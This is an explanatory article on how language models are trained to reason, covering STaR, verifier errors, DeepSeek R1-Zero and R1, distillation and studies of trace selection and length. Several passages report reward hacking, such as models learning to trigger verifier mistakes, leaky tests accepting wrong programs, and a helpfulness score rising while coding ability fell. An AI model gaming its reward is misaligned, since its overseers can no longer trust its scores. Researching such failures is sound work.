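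Still, training on lucky traces isn't as hopeless as it sounds. A guess at a four-option question earns a reward a quarter of the time, and a sound solution earns one every time. Over many attempts, reinforcement learning favours the sound method, provided that the model sometimes finds it. Zelikman and colleagues also asked 20 crowd workers to rank explanations for questions that GPT-J had answered correctly both before and after STaR. The workers were 30% more likely to rank the later explanation higher, so the loop had improved some of the reasoning as well as the answers. (They also preferred STaR's explanations to human ones, but the human set included efforts such as "The only answer that makes sense".)

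*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors by verifiers, gives a useful way to think about this. Let ρ<sup>+</sup> be the chance that a verifier rewards a bad attempt and ρ<sup>−</sup> the chance that it rejects a good one. A good attempt then earns 1 − ρ<sup>−</sup> on average and a bad one earns ρ<sup>+</sup>, which leaves a gap of

$$(1 - \rho^-) - \rho^+$$

If "good" means soundly reasoned, and every bad attempt is a guess among four options, ρ<sup>+</sup> is 0.25 and the gap is 0.75, which still gives training ample signal. Whether the errors follow a pattern matters more, because a model can learn to trigger a mistake that the verifier makes every time, but it can't learn to guess luckily.

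Tests for computer code can accept wrong programs. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites an audit of two public sets of coding tasks, in which the tests for 25% to 28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong program. In the paper's own experiment, a model trained on leaky tests and one trained on repaired tests both improved. The share of reward that went to wrong programs stayed flat, so the model trained on leaky tests didn't learn to exploit them more as training went on. A more capable model or a longer run might still find more of the flaws in the tests.

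Verifiers also reject correct answers. A simple program may mark 0.5 as wrong when the reference answer is 1/2, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that many systems therefore add software that recognises equivalent expressions. In rejection sampling, this error only discards a good trace, but in reinforcement learning with negative weights, it pushes the model away from a correct solution.

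### Checks that look at the reasoning

A step scorer could catch the squirrel trace, but it needs step labels and risks reward hacking. Another option is a general language model that reads the trace and judges it. FAPO used a 32-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-32B, to look for flawed reasoning behind right answers, and treated the traces it caught as wrong answers. FAPO also found that flawed traces that reach the right answer help early in training, when a model can't yet produce sound ones, but that rewarding them later holds the model back. A strict judge may therefore be more useful late in training than at the start.

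*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tests reasoning by giving a second model the question and the trace and asking it to predict the answer. This test would probably flag the trace about Billy, since a reader of that reasoning would choose the airport. It would miss the squirrel trace, because anyone can guess "tree" from the question.

Computer-checked proofs leave the least room for a model to succeed by luck. In a proof language such as Lean, a program accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, so it rejects a proof with a false step even when the conclusion is true. Zelikman and colleagues discuss earlier work that trained a model by sampling many proofs and checking them this way. It needed problems already translated into Lean and a model already trained on a large body of mathematics. Many subjects have no problems translated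 into such a language. Even in mathematics, Lean checks only the formal proof, not the ordinary prose in which the model planned it, and a bad translation of the problem can lead to a valid proof of the wrong statement.

### R1-Zero learns without examples

DeepSeek chose simple answer checks and applied them on a huge scale. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, published the work in *Nature*, and the longer text of *DeepSeek-R1* gives the details of the data. The reinforcement learning drew on four kinds of reasoning problem:

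| Subject | Problems | What the verifier checks |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | Whether the answer matches the reference |
| Code | 17,000 competition problems and 8,000 bug fixes | Whether the program passes its tests |
| Science | 22,000 | Whether the model chose the right option, out of four to eight |
| Logic | 15,000 | Whether the option or number is right |

A random guess passes the check on a science question between 12.5% and 25% of the time, and on a mathematics problem almost never.

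R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek prompted it to reason between one pair of tags and answer between another, with no advice on how to reason. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, and DeepSeek ran 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts. On the hardest of the five levels in the MATH problem set, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%.

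The style of the traces changed too. DeepSeek counted words that signal second thoughts, such as "mistake", "verify" and "check", and found five to seven times as many at the end of training as at the start. The word "wait" hardly appeared early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became common after step 8,000. In one trace that DeepSeek highlights, the model stops partway through an equation with nested square roots to write "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", then starts checking its work from the beginning.

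DeepSeek presents this as a model discovering how to reflect, but details in its own account make the discovery look less sudden. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped. The extra room may explain part of the late surge in "wait". Although nobody fine-tuned R1-Zero on example traces, its pretraining text contained a lot of written reasoning. DeepSeek says that it did not deliberately include synthetic data, but that some of the web pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. Reinforcement learning could then select and strengthen habits that the pretrained model already had in some form.

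This would also explain the method's timing. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 5*, several sources suggest that such training became workable only with base models from about 2024 onwards. STaR had already shown the need for some minimum ability, as the older and smaller GPT-2 could not start the loop even on arithmetic.

### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's traces were hard to read, mixed languages, and ended in an answer with no explanation. The model was also weak at tasks such as writing. DeepSeek used it as a source of data for R1, a more presentable model built in four stages.

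To build a small starting set, DeepSeek gathered thousands of varied problems and had R1-Zero write several traces for each at a temperature of 1.0. It kept those with right answers and a readable format, using SymPy to compare mathematical expressions and simple rules to catch repetition and mixed languages. People rewrote some of the traces, a language model rewrote the rest using those as examples, and people checked the results. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, translated passages that were in the wrong language into the language of the question and wrote a readable solution to follow each trace. For trivial sums, DeepSeek had V3 write traces of two or three sentences, so that the new model would learn to reason briefly about simple problems. Fine-tuning V3-Base on this set produced a model called Dev1.

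Reinforcement learning on reasoning then turned Dev1 into Dev2. The training was much like R1-Zero's, with the added reward for staying in one language.

**A large filtered set.** DeepSeek sampled several traces per problem from the model trained in the previous stage and kept only the correct ones. This time it included problems that a simple program can't check. For these, V3 compared the response with the reference answer, under instructions to consider the key reasoning steps as well as the conclusion. DeepSeek also threw out traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. To the 600,000 or so reasoning examples it added about 200,000 on writing, translation, factual questions and other general tasks. Some of these had reasoning that V3 wrote on request, but a greeting such as "hello" got none. DeepSeek went back to V3-Base again and fine-tuned it on the whole set to make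 Dev3. (It used the same set to train smaller models.)

The last stage was reinforcement learning on a mix of reasoning problems and general requests, and it ran for 1,700 steps. DeepSeek used the learned scorers for helpfulness and safety only in the final 400 steps, because longer training against them led to reward hacking. In one run, the helpfulness score kept rising while the model got worse at competitive programming.

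The scores after each stage show what each kind of training contributed:

| Test | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese mathematics olympiad) | 88.1% | 58.0% | 73.9% | 77.3% | 78.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.2% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces rating (competitive programming) | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
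| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 78.1% | 83.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 24.7% | 50.1% | 55.8% | 62.1% | 87.6% |

Dev1 scores below R1-Zero in mathematics, but it is a fresh copy of V3-Base trained on only a few thousand traces. R1-Zero started from the same base model and scored 15.6% on AIME when its training began, so the small set brought that model most of the way to R1-Zero's eventual score. Reinforcement learning and the large set then closed the gap on AIME, but R1-Zero still beats the finished R1 on the Chinese olympiad and on graduate-level science. DeepSeek suggests that R1-Zero's raw reasoning may have potential beyond what human habits of thought allow. The scores fit that idea, but the two models' training differs in so many ways that the rewriting may not explain R1's lower scores.

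The large set also limits the damage from lucky guesses, because multiple-choice science questions supply under 2% of its reasoning examples, while mathematics and code supply about 97%. DeepSeek also collected 7,655 code problems from two competition websites that don't publish their tests, and had a model write programs to generate test inputs. It then dropped any test that a known correct solution failed, and from the rest picked tests that known incorrect solutions failed. None of this guarantees that the reasoning in a trace is sound, but it makes a right answer better evidence that it is.

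Once a model can solve the problems, sampling and filtering its traces is cheap. Creating R1's fine-tuning data took about 5,000 GPU hours, or $10,000 at DeepSeek's assumed rental price. Training R1-Zero cost $202,000, and the stages of R1 cost another $82,000, not counting the base model.

### How later open models vary the recipe

The researcher Huan Sun says in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* that R1 has been "quite influential" among AI researchers. *SAIL-VL2 Technical Report* describes training that alternates fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, much as R1's did, but uses different data at almost every stage. Its starting traces come from known answers rather than from its own version of R1-Zero. Before reinforcement learning, the team had a language model turn multiple-choice questions with numerical or symbolic answers into open questions,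 which removes most of the reward for guessing.

The team also had the model attempt each problem four times. For reasoning tasks, it dropped the problems that the model solved every time or never. A problem that the model solves half the time has an 87.5% chance of being kept, while one that it solves 95% of the time has only about a 19% chance. When all the attempts at a problem get the same reward, the model learns nothing from them under a training method that compares attempts with one another.

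After that round, the SAIL-VL2 team used rejection sampling to collect 100,000 of the model's own best traces and mixed them with 900,000 examples without reasoning, so that the model would learn to answer simple questions directly. By comparison, reasoning problems make up about three quarters of the examples in R1's large set. In the last stage, the SAIL-VL2 team rewarded the reasoning as well as the answer, with a score of 0 or 1 for whether the reasoning was logical, factually grounded and consistent with the answer. DeepSeek had avoided such learned scores for reasoning problems.

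Other developers also train on the wrong traces, which rejection sampling discards. A model that solves a problem one time in five produces about 13 of these in 16 tries. Yu and colleagues describe two methods from 2026 that use them, bringing fine-tuning closer to reinforcement learning. RIFT gives every correct trace the same positive reward and every wrong one the same negative reward. NFT builds an implicit model of the wrong traces and trains the real model to move away from it.

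Some methods use no reference answers. *Checking the Checkers* lists rewards based on a majority vote among the model's own attempts, or on a judge that follows written criteria. Zelikman and colleagues suggested the majority vote in 2022 as a way to run STaR on questions without known answers. Voting lets the model train on far more questions, but if the model makes the same mistake in most of its attempts, the vote rewards the mistake and each round of training makes it more common.

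## How is one model's reasoning used to train another?

A model that solves a problem one time in a hundred will seldom write a good trace for it, however carefully the developer filters. A stronger model, the teacher, can supply the missing trace for a student model to train on. This form of distillation works like rejection sampling, except that the teacher writes the traces:

1. Choose problems with reference answers.
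2. Have the teacher write a trace and an answer for each problem.
3. Discard the traces that end in a wrong answer.
4. Fine-tune the student on the rest.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this on a small scale in *Reasoning Like an Economist*. They tested six existing models on published economics questions, picked the 15 categories where the models did worst, and drew 1,800 problems from them, taking more from categories with higher error rates. The teacher was QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, which had to put its final choice in a box so that a program could find it. It answered 868 problems correctly, and its reasoning traces for those problems became the training set for a student model with 7 billion parameters.

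The filter therefore removed 52% of the problems, probably including most of the hardest, although the team had chosen these categories for their difficulty. Many of the questions are multiple choice, so some of the remaining traces may have reached the right answer by guessing. Reinforcement learning needs only the reference answers, and Zhou and colleagues used the full set for that later stage.

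### Early versions

The procedure dates from 2022. In *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers*, Ho, Schmid and Yun (2022) fine-tuned small versions of GPT-3 on traces from a much larger version with 175 billion parameters. On MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, a student with 6.7 billion parameters scored 5% when prompted to reason, 33% after training on one trace per problem, and 53% after training on up to 64 different traces per problem. The teacher scored 79%. The student beat the teacher at working out dates, by 84% to 74%, but it had trained on that one kind of question, with the wrong traces removed, while the teacher had only a general instruction to think step by step. On CommonsenseQA, however, the same student scored 57% after training on traces and 76% after training on answers alone.

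In *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a student model to produce answers and reasoning as separate tasks. A label in each prompt indicated which to produce, and training added the two losses together. The trained student could then answer without generating the reasoning first. On one benchmark, a student with 770 million parameters beat the 540-billion-parameter PaLM, using only 80% of the available training data. Microsoft's Orca, also from 2023, was trained on explanations that GPT-4 and ChatGPT wrote in response to general requests.

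### The students of R1

In January 2025, DeepSeek did the same with far longer traces. It took the roughly 800,000 examples that it had used to fine-tune R1 and trained six smaller open models on them, four from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family. Each student went through the data two or three times. DeepSeek gave them no reinforcement learning, although it expected that this would improve them substantially. *DeepSeek-R1* reports these scores, all from early 2025:

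| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (coding) | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% | 32.9% | 759 |
| Qwen student, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% | 954 |
| Qwen student, 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 37.6% | 1,189 |
| Llama student, 8 billion | 50.4% | 89.1% | 49.0% | 39.6% | 1,205 |
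| Qwen student, 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 53.1% | 1,481 |
| Qwen student, 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% | 1,691 |
| Llama student, 70 billion | 70.0% | 94.5% | 65.2% | 57.5% | 1,633 |
| R1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% | 2,029 |

The smallest student has about 1/450 as many parameters as R1, yet it scored three times as high as GPT-4o on the AIME math exam. It did much worse than GPT-4o on graduate-level science and on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, so its math scores don't mean it was the better model overall.

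DeepSeek also checked whether a small model could reach the same level without a teacher. It ran reinforcement learning on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model for more than 10,000 steps, about as many as for R1-Zero. The resulting model scored 47.0% on AIME and 40.2% on LiveCodeBench, against 72.6% and 57.2% for the student trained on traces. In DeepSeek's earliest experiments, reinforcement learning barely improved the AIME scores of models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, and the models started to repeat themselves as their responses grew longer.

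A plausible explanation is that a small model can learn methods from traces that it would almost never find by itself. But the comparison leaves out the training of the teacher, R1, which required reinforcement learning on a large model. DeepSeek itself concludes that going beyond existing abilities may still require such training. The experiment also compared distillation with reinforcement learning alone, though a developer can do one after the other.

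A newer student model soon scored much higher on the same exam. *On-Policy Distillation*, published by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab in October 2025, mentions an 8-billion-parameter student of a later version of R1 that reached 86%.

### Where copied traces fall short

Suppose a student is working out 17 × 6 and writes "7 × 6 is 48". A strong teacher would hardly ever write that, so its traces contain no examples of how to continue from there. The student must then predict the next token after text unlike anything in its training data, which makes another mistake more likely, and so on. Researchers call this compounding error, and exposure bias can lead to it over a long response.

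Even a very reliable student will run into it. If the student has one chance in 10,000 of making such a mistake at each token, the chance of at least one in an 18-token trace is about 0.2%. In a trace of 5,355 tokens, the average in R1's fine-tuning set, it is

$$1 - 0.9999^{5355} \approx 41\%$$

R1's traces include self-corrections, and a student model can learn from them to check its work. But R1 is correcting its own mistakes, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters makes different ones. Roboticists met the same problem long before language model researchers did. A good driver rarely drifts to the edge of the road, so a car trained only to copy that driver gets few examples of how to steer back.

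### The student writes and the teacher scores

The remedy is to let the student write the text. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, had small students at Google DeepMind write their own responses, and used the teacher's probabilities for each token as the training signal. On arithmetic reasoning, the students' average improvement was 1.9 times as large as with the usual forms of distillation. The approach is called on-policy distillation because the training text is on-policy data. In the version from Thinking Machines Lab, it works like this:

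1. The student writes a trace for a problem.
2. The teacher processes the finished trace once, which gives the probability that the teacher would have assigned to each token. It doesn't write anything.
3. A program compares that probability with the student's own.
4. Training makes a token more likely if the teacher rated it higher than the student did, and less likely if the teacher rated it lower.

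On-policy distillation gives the student feedback on every token of its own attempts. Reinforcement learning also uses the student's own attempts, but it gives only one score for a trace that may be thousands of tokens long. Copying gives feedback on every token, but on text the student didn't write.

The quantity it reduces is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. At one position in the text, it is

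$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_T) = \sum_{v} \pi_\theta(v)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v)}{\pi_T(v)}$$

Here *v* runs over the possible next tokens, π<sub>θ</sub>(*v*) is the student's probability for a token, and π<sub>*T*</sub>(*v*) is the teacher's. Both depend on the problem and on what the student has written so far. Take a position with only two possible tokens:

| Token | Student | Teacher | Reward if the student writes it, log(teacher/student) |
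|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.7 | +0.336 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.511 |

The divergence is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.7) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.3), which is −0.168 + 0.255, or about 0.087 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). It is the negative of the average reward, so raising the reward lowers the divergence. Training moves the student towards A until its probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, where the divergence is zero.

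"Reverse" means that the formula weights each token by the student's probability. Fine-tuning on a teacher's traces in effect reduces the forward divergence, which swaps the two models and weights each token by the teacher's probability. The difference matters when the student is too small to match the teacher exactly. Suppose a problem has two good methods, and the teacher uses each about half the time and almost never writes nonsense:

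| | Method A | Method B | Nonsense | Forward divergence | Reverse divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.499 | 0.499 | 0.002 | | |
| Student that spreads its probability evenly | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.39 | 1.44 |
| Student that sticks to method A | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.61 | 0.64 |

The forward divergence favours the student that covers both methods, even though it writes nonsense a third of the time. The reverse divergence favours the student that has learned one method properly, but this reduces variety. Agarwal and colleagues found that the better choice depended on the task. For their main results on GSM8K, they used the forward divergence on the student's own text.

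Thinking Machines Lab illustrates the scores with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan, where the right answer is 0 because the ice melts. A 4-billion-parameter student treats the question as plain arithmetic and gets it wrong. The scores, which are based on the teacher's probabilities, penalise the tokens that begin the phrases where the student goes wrong. The wrong final answer gets no penalty, because it follows predictably from everything before it.

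Thinking Machines Lab calls this reward "unhackable" because a student can score well only by writing text to which the teacher assigns high probability. But the score measures agreement with the teacher, so if the teacher is wrong about the ice cubes, the student learns to be wrong too. The student may also pick up traits nobody meant to pass on.

### What it costs

The clearest figures come from Alibaba's technical report on its Qwen3 models, as Thinking Machines Lab relays them. Alibaba first trained a student on a teacher's text and then continued in two different ways:

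| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the teacher's text | 55.0% | 55.6% | Not reported |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| Or then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation reached higher scores with a tenth of the computing time. As with the R1 students, that figure leaves out the time spent training the teacher.

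Thinking Machines Lab tried to reproduce the result with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Fine-tuning on traces for 400,000 problems brought the model to 60% on AIME 2024. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation, on about 77,000 problems, then raised it to 70%. The company estimates that reaching 70% by fine-tuning alone would have taken about two million problems. That would have required 9 times as much computation if the traces already existed, or 30 times as much if the teacher still had to write them. These estimates are weaker evidence than Alibaba's GPU hours because they are extrapolated from a trend line, and nobody ran the two-million-problem version.

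In another experiment, the company trained a model by reinforcement learning, then used it to teach a fresh copy of the original model. The copy matched its teacher's performance in fewer than 10 steps, while reinforcement learning had needed 70, and the total computation was 50 to 100 times lower. Most of the effort in reinforcement learning evidently goes into finding a way to reason, which a student can skip by learning from a teacher that has already found one.

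The student can also learn from very few problems. In one run it trained on a single question, about the limit of an expression with cube roots, and wrote 5,120 attempts at it over 20 training steps. It came close to the teacher's AIME score. The student was learning how the teacher would continue thousands of different attempts, whereas reinforcement learning on one repeated question often teaches a model to memorise the answer.

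### When it fails

The student has to be reasonably good before on-policy distillation starts, because the teacher can't reward a method the student never uses. Agarwal and colleagues and Thinking Machines Lab therefore both generally began by fine-tuning the student on existing text. This teaches the student new behaviour, which on-policy distillation then refines.

The developer also needs the teacher's probabilities for text that the student wrote. Anyone can compute these for an open model. A company that sells access to a closed model may provide only finished text. A developer can train the student on that text if the terms allow it, but can't use it to score the student's own writing token by token.

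A model can also be its own teacher, which would avoid the need for a stronger one. The teacher is the same model with the solution added to its prompt, much like the hints in STaR. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026) found that this method made five Qwen3 and OLMo reasoning models worse on long traces. One possible reason is that a teacher that can see the solution has little need to explore or double-check, so it would give those steps low probability and training would discourage the student from taking them.

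It is also unsettled whether the student's traces need to be newly sampled during training. On-policy distillation samples new traces throughout, which is slow. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) argues that student traces collected offline are often a better choice. The student would still get feedback on the kinds of mistakes it makes, though the traces would gradually go out of date as it improved.

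Training a model on its own text can also make it worse. When Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on its own unfiltered responses, the model got worse at following instructions. On average, such training should change nothing, but each batch differs slightly from the model's overall output distribution, and after a few updates the old responses no longer match what the model would write. A fixed teacher counters this drift because the student's target stays the same.

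### What open models used in 2026

By 2026, several developers of large open models had adopted on-policy distillation, including Xiaomi for MiMo, Zhipu for GLM-5 and Nvidia for Nemotron-Cascade 2. They still use the older methods too. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a pipeline that uses fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation in turn.

DeepSeek first trains separate specialists in fields such as mathematics and coding, each with fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. It also trains separate versions for different amounts of reasoning. More than ten of these models then act as teachers for a single student, which learns mainly from the specialist in each problem's field. The training loss is a weighted sum of the reverse divergences from all the teachers. This step replaced DeepSeek's earlier stage of reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks. Distillation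 is used here to combine many specialists into one model, rather than for its original purpose of making small models out of large ones. The larger version of the combined model has 1.6 trillion parameters.

DeepSeek also computes the score differently. Thinking Machines Lab scores only the token that the student generated. In the two-token example, that gives either +0.336 or −0.511, depending on which token is sampled, while the average is −0.087. DeepSeek found that this noise often made training unstable, so it compares the two models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, about 128,000, at each position. Saving all those probabilities for every teacher would take too much storage, so DeepSeek saves the output of each teacher's last layer and recomputes the probabilities from it as needed.

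## Which reasoning traces teach best?

DeepSeek trained each of its student models on about 800,000 traces. Soon afterwards, two teams got good results with about a thousand, and researchers have since compared traces by number, length, teacher model and problem difficulty. The effects of these properties are hard to separate because hard problems get longer traces, and some teacher models produce far longer traces than others for the same problem. Few experiments change one property while keeping the others fixed, along with the student model and the amount of training.

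### A thousand examples

For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions, more than half of them mathematics problems from one large dataset, and had a Google Gemini model write a trace for each. They removed questions with errors or bad formatting, then every question that either of two Qwen models could solve, which left 24,496. From these they drew 1,000 questions across 50 subject areas, favouring those with long traces.

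The student was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model with 32 billion parameters. To test their selection, Muennighoff and colleagues also trained it on other samples from the pool:

| Training set | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 at random | 36.7% | 90.6% | 52.0% |
| 1,000 spread evenly across subjects | 26.7% | 91.2% | 54.6% |
| The selected 1,000 | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
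| All 59,000 | 53.3% | 92.8% | 58.1% |

Training on the full pool took 394 GPU hours, and training on the selected thousand took 7. AIME has only 30 problems, so the difference between 50.0% and 53.3% is a single problem, and the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from −13 to +20 points. The experiment therefore can't rule out a sizeable benefit from the other 58,000 examples. The evidence that selection matters is stronger, because the interval for the evenly spread thousand runs from 40 to 10 points below the selected thousand.

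Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained the same student on only 817 examples in *LIMO*. They started from tens of millions of problems, dropped those that a small mathematics model solved within a few attempts, and kept only problems that R1 and other strong models often got wrong. They then picked well-organised solutions that explained the difficult steps at length and included frequent checks. The resulting model averaged 72.8% on ten tests, while the same student trained on OpenThoughts-114K, a public set of 114,000 examples with R1's traces, averaged 58.3%.

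That comparison may overstate the small set's advantage. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the larger set, reports that its own 32-billion-parameter model trained on that set averages 83.7% on three mathematics tests. Ye and colleagues' model trained on the larger set averages 70.4% on the same tests, and LIMO averages 81.3%. The two teams' results for the larger set differ by more than LIMO's lead, so differences in training or scoring could account for all of that lead.

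Both small-data teams think that the student could already reason after pretraining, and that a few good examples only bring out that ability. Ye and colleagues tested the idea on Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an older model of the same size whose pretraining data contained less high-quality mathematical text. After training on the same 817 examples, it scored 10.0% on AIME 2024, while the newer model scored 57.1%. A small training set evidently works well only if the student has already learned enough mathematics in pretraining.

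A thousand examples may not be enough for a student model to reach its best performance. R1's 32-billion-parameter student scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, and Muennighoff and colleagues say it is an open question whether 1,000 examples could match that.

### More examples or more passes

Guha and colleagues, by contrast, ran more than 1,000 experiments to find the best option at each stage of building a dataset. Most of the experiments trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student on 31,600 examples. They then used the resulting recipe to build a dataset of 1.2 million examples. Scores on many tests were still rising at that size, although scores on two of the easier mathematics tests were close to the maximum. The finished model scored 53.3% on AIME 2025, 15 percentage points more than R1's student of the same size.

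A very different result comes from Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They gave every model the same amount of training, 51,200 updates to its parameters with one example per update. A model could use 51,200 different examples once each, or go through 400 examples 128 times. One pass through the data is an epoch. The scores below are averages over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA:

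| Epochs | Different examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6% | 25.4% | 21.8% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5% | 37.6% | 25.7% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% |

Olmo3-7B did more than twice as well when trained on 1,600 examples as on 51,200. Repeating examples stops helping roughly when the model has memorised them. After 16 epochs, Olmo3-7B's top guess for the next token is right for 98% of the tokens in its training traces, and more epochs add almost nothing. Further repetition seriously harms Qwen3-4B, which memorises faster. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest tracking next-token accuracy on the training traces to decide when to stop.

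The researchers don't know why repeating the same traces helps. The models' loss on unseen traces goes up, which is usually a sign of overfitting, yet their test scores improve. Part of the reason is that repetition teaches a model to finish its attempts. After one epoch, the models finished only 24% of their attempts within 30,000 tokens, compared with 89% after 32 epochs. An attempt that never reaches an answer scores nothing, so some of the gain may have little to do with better reasoning.

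The two findings are compatible because the teams held different things fixed. Guha and colleagues trained for 13 epochs on their smallest sets and 5 on anything above about 3,000 examples, so a bigger dataset also meant much more training. Counting repeats, the student processed about 4,100 examples when trained on a set of 316, and 158,000 when trained on a set of 31,600. Kopiczko and colleagues fixed that total, so each new example replaced a repeat.

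New examples are worth adding if the teacher is good and the student can still go through them enough times. When Olmo3-7B made 16 passes over mathematics traces written by Qwen3-8B, going from 400 examples to 1,600 raised its average score from 26.1% to 35.5%. With traces from the smaller Qwen3-0.6B, the same increase raised it only from 20.6% to 20.8%.

This experiment doesn't show that DeepSeek should have used fewer traces, because, counting repeats, DeepSeek's students processed more than 30 times as many examples as any model in the experiment. Guha and colleagues' large dataset has 16 traces for each question, so its 1.2 million examples contain at most about 75,000 different questions.

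### How long a trace should be

A long trace can include every step and check the work, but it takes more compute to train on and gives the model more chances to make mistakes. Yu and colleagues cite a finding by Wu and others that accuracy rises with length up to a point and then falls. The best length is longer for harder tasks and shorter for more capable models. If that is right, no single length is best for a whole dataset.

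The largest direct test found no benefit from shortening. Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026), in *Compress-Distill*, had two teachers, Qwen3.5-397B and gpt-oss-120b, write about 283,000 correct traces each for questions in mathematics, science, medicine and common sense. Two other models then rewrote every trace, keeping the essential steps. The rewritten traces were between 9% and 21% of the original length on average. The table gives overall accuracy after full fine-tuning, taking the better of the two rewritten versions each time:

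| Student | Qwen3.5 traces, full | Qwen3.5 traces, compressed | gpt-oss traces, full | gpt-oss traces, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 0.8 billion parameters | 53.2% | 50.0% | 57.7% | 51.9% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 71.5% | 66.5% | 75.4% | 67.1% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 86.6% | 83.4% | 86.6% | 83.0% |
| gpt-oss, 20 billion | 81.5% | 76.9% | 84.4% | 77.6% |

Full traces produced more accurate students in every comparison, both here and in six others that used a less resource-intensive form of fine-tuning. This held even though Griot and colleagues cut off every answer at 8,192 tokens, which mostly hurt the students that had learned to write at length. But compressing the traces made training 2 to 7.6 times as fast and the students' own reasoning 3 to 19 times shorter. A company that runs a model for millions of users might well accept a three-point loss in accuracy for those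 savings.

Griot and colleagues also truncated some of the original traces to the length of the shortest rewritten ones. The Llama student did substantially worse with truncated traces than with rewritten ones, so a good summary keeps something that the opening of a trace lacks. The 9-billion and 20-billion-parameter students did about as well with truncated traces as with the most heavily compressed ones.

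This test varies the amount of training as well as the length of the traces. Every student made a single pass over the data, so those with compressed traces trained on only 12% to 30% as many tokens. Kopiczko and colleagues' findings on repetition suggest that several passes over the short traces might close some of the gap, using no more compute than one pass over the long ones.

Guha and colleagues tried a harsher cut on 12,000 traces, removing the passages where the teacher reconsiders its work, which they found by searching for phrases such as "wait". The average trace shrank from about 11,600 tokens to 330, and the student's AIME 2024 score fell from 34% to 5%. Dropping every trace longer than 8,192 tokens instead lowered the score to 22%. But that also shrinks the dataset and removes many of the hardest problems, so the lower score doesn't show that long traces are better for the same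 problem.

### Cutting out the middle

A more modest cut may do no harm at all. Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, kept the beginning and end of each trace and removed steps from the middle, about 20% of all tokens. They compared this with keeping only the beginning or only the end, and averaged the results over AIME 2024, GPQA Diamond and MATH-500:

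| Student and data | Full trace | Beginning only | End only | Beginning and end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, 1,000 questions from *s1* | 73.5% | 73.7% | 71.8% | 75.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, 100,000 from *OpenThoughts* | 65.8% | 62.2% | 59.9% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, 100,000 from *OpenThoughts* | 59.0% | 58.2% | 52.7% | 60.0% |

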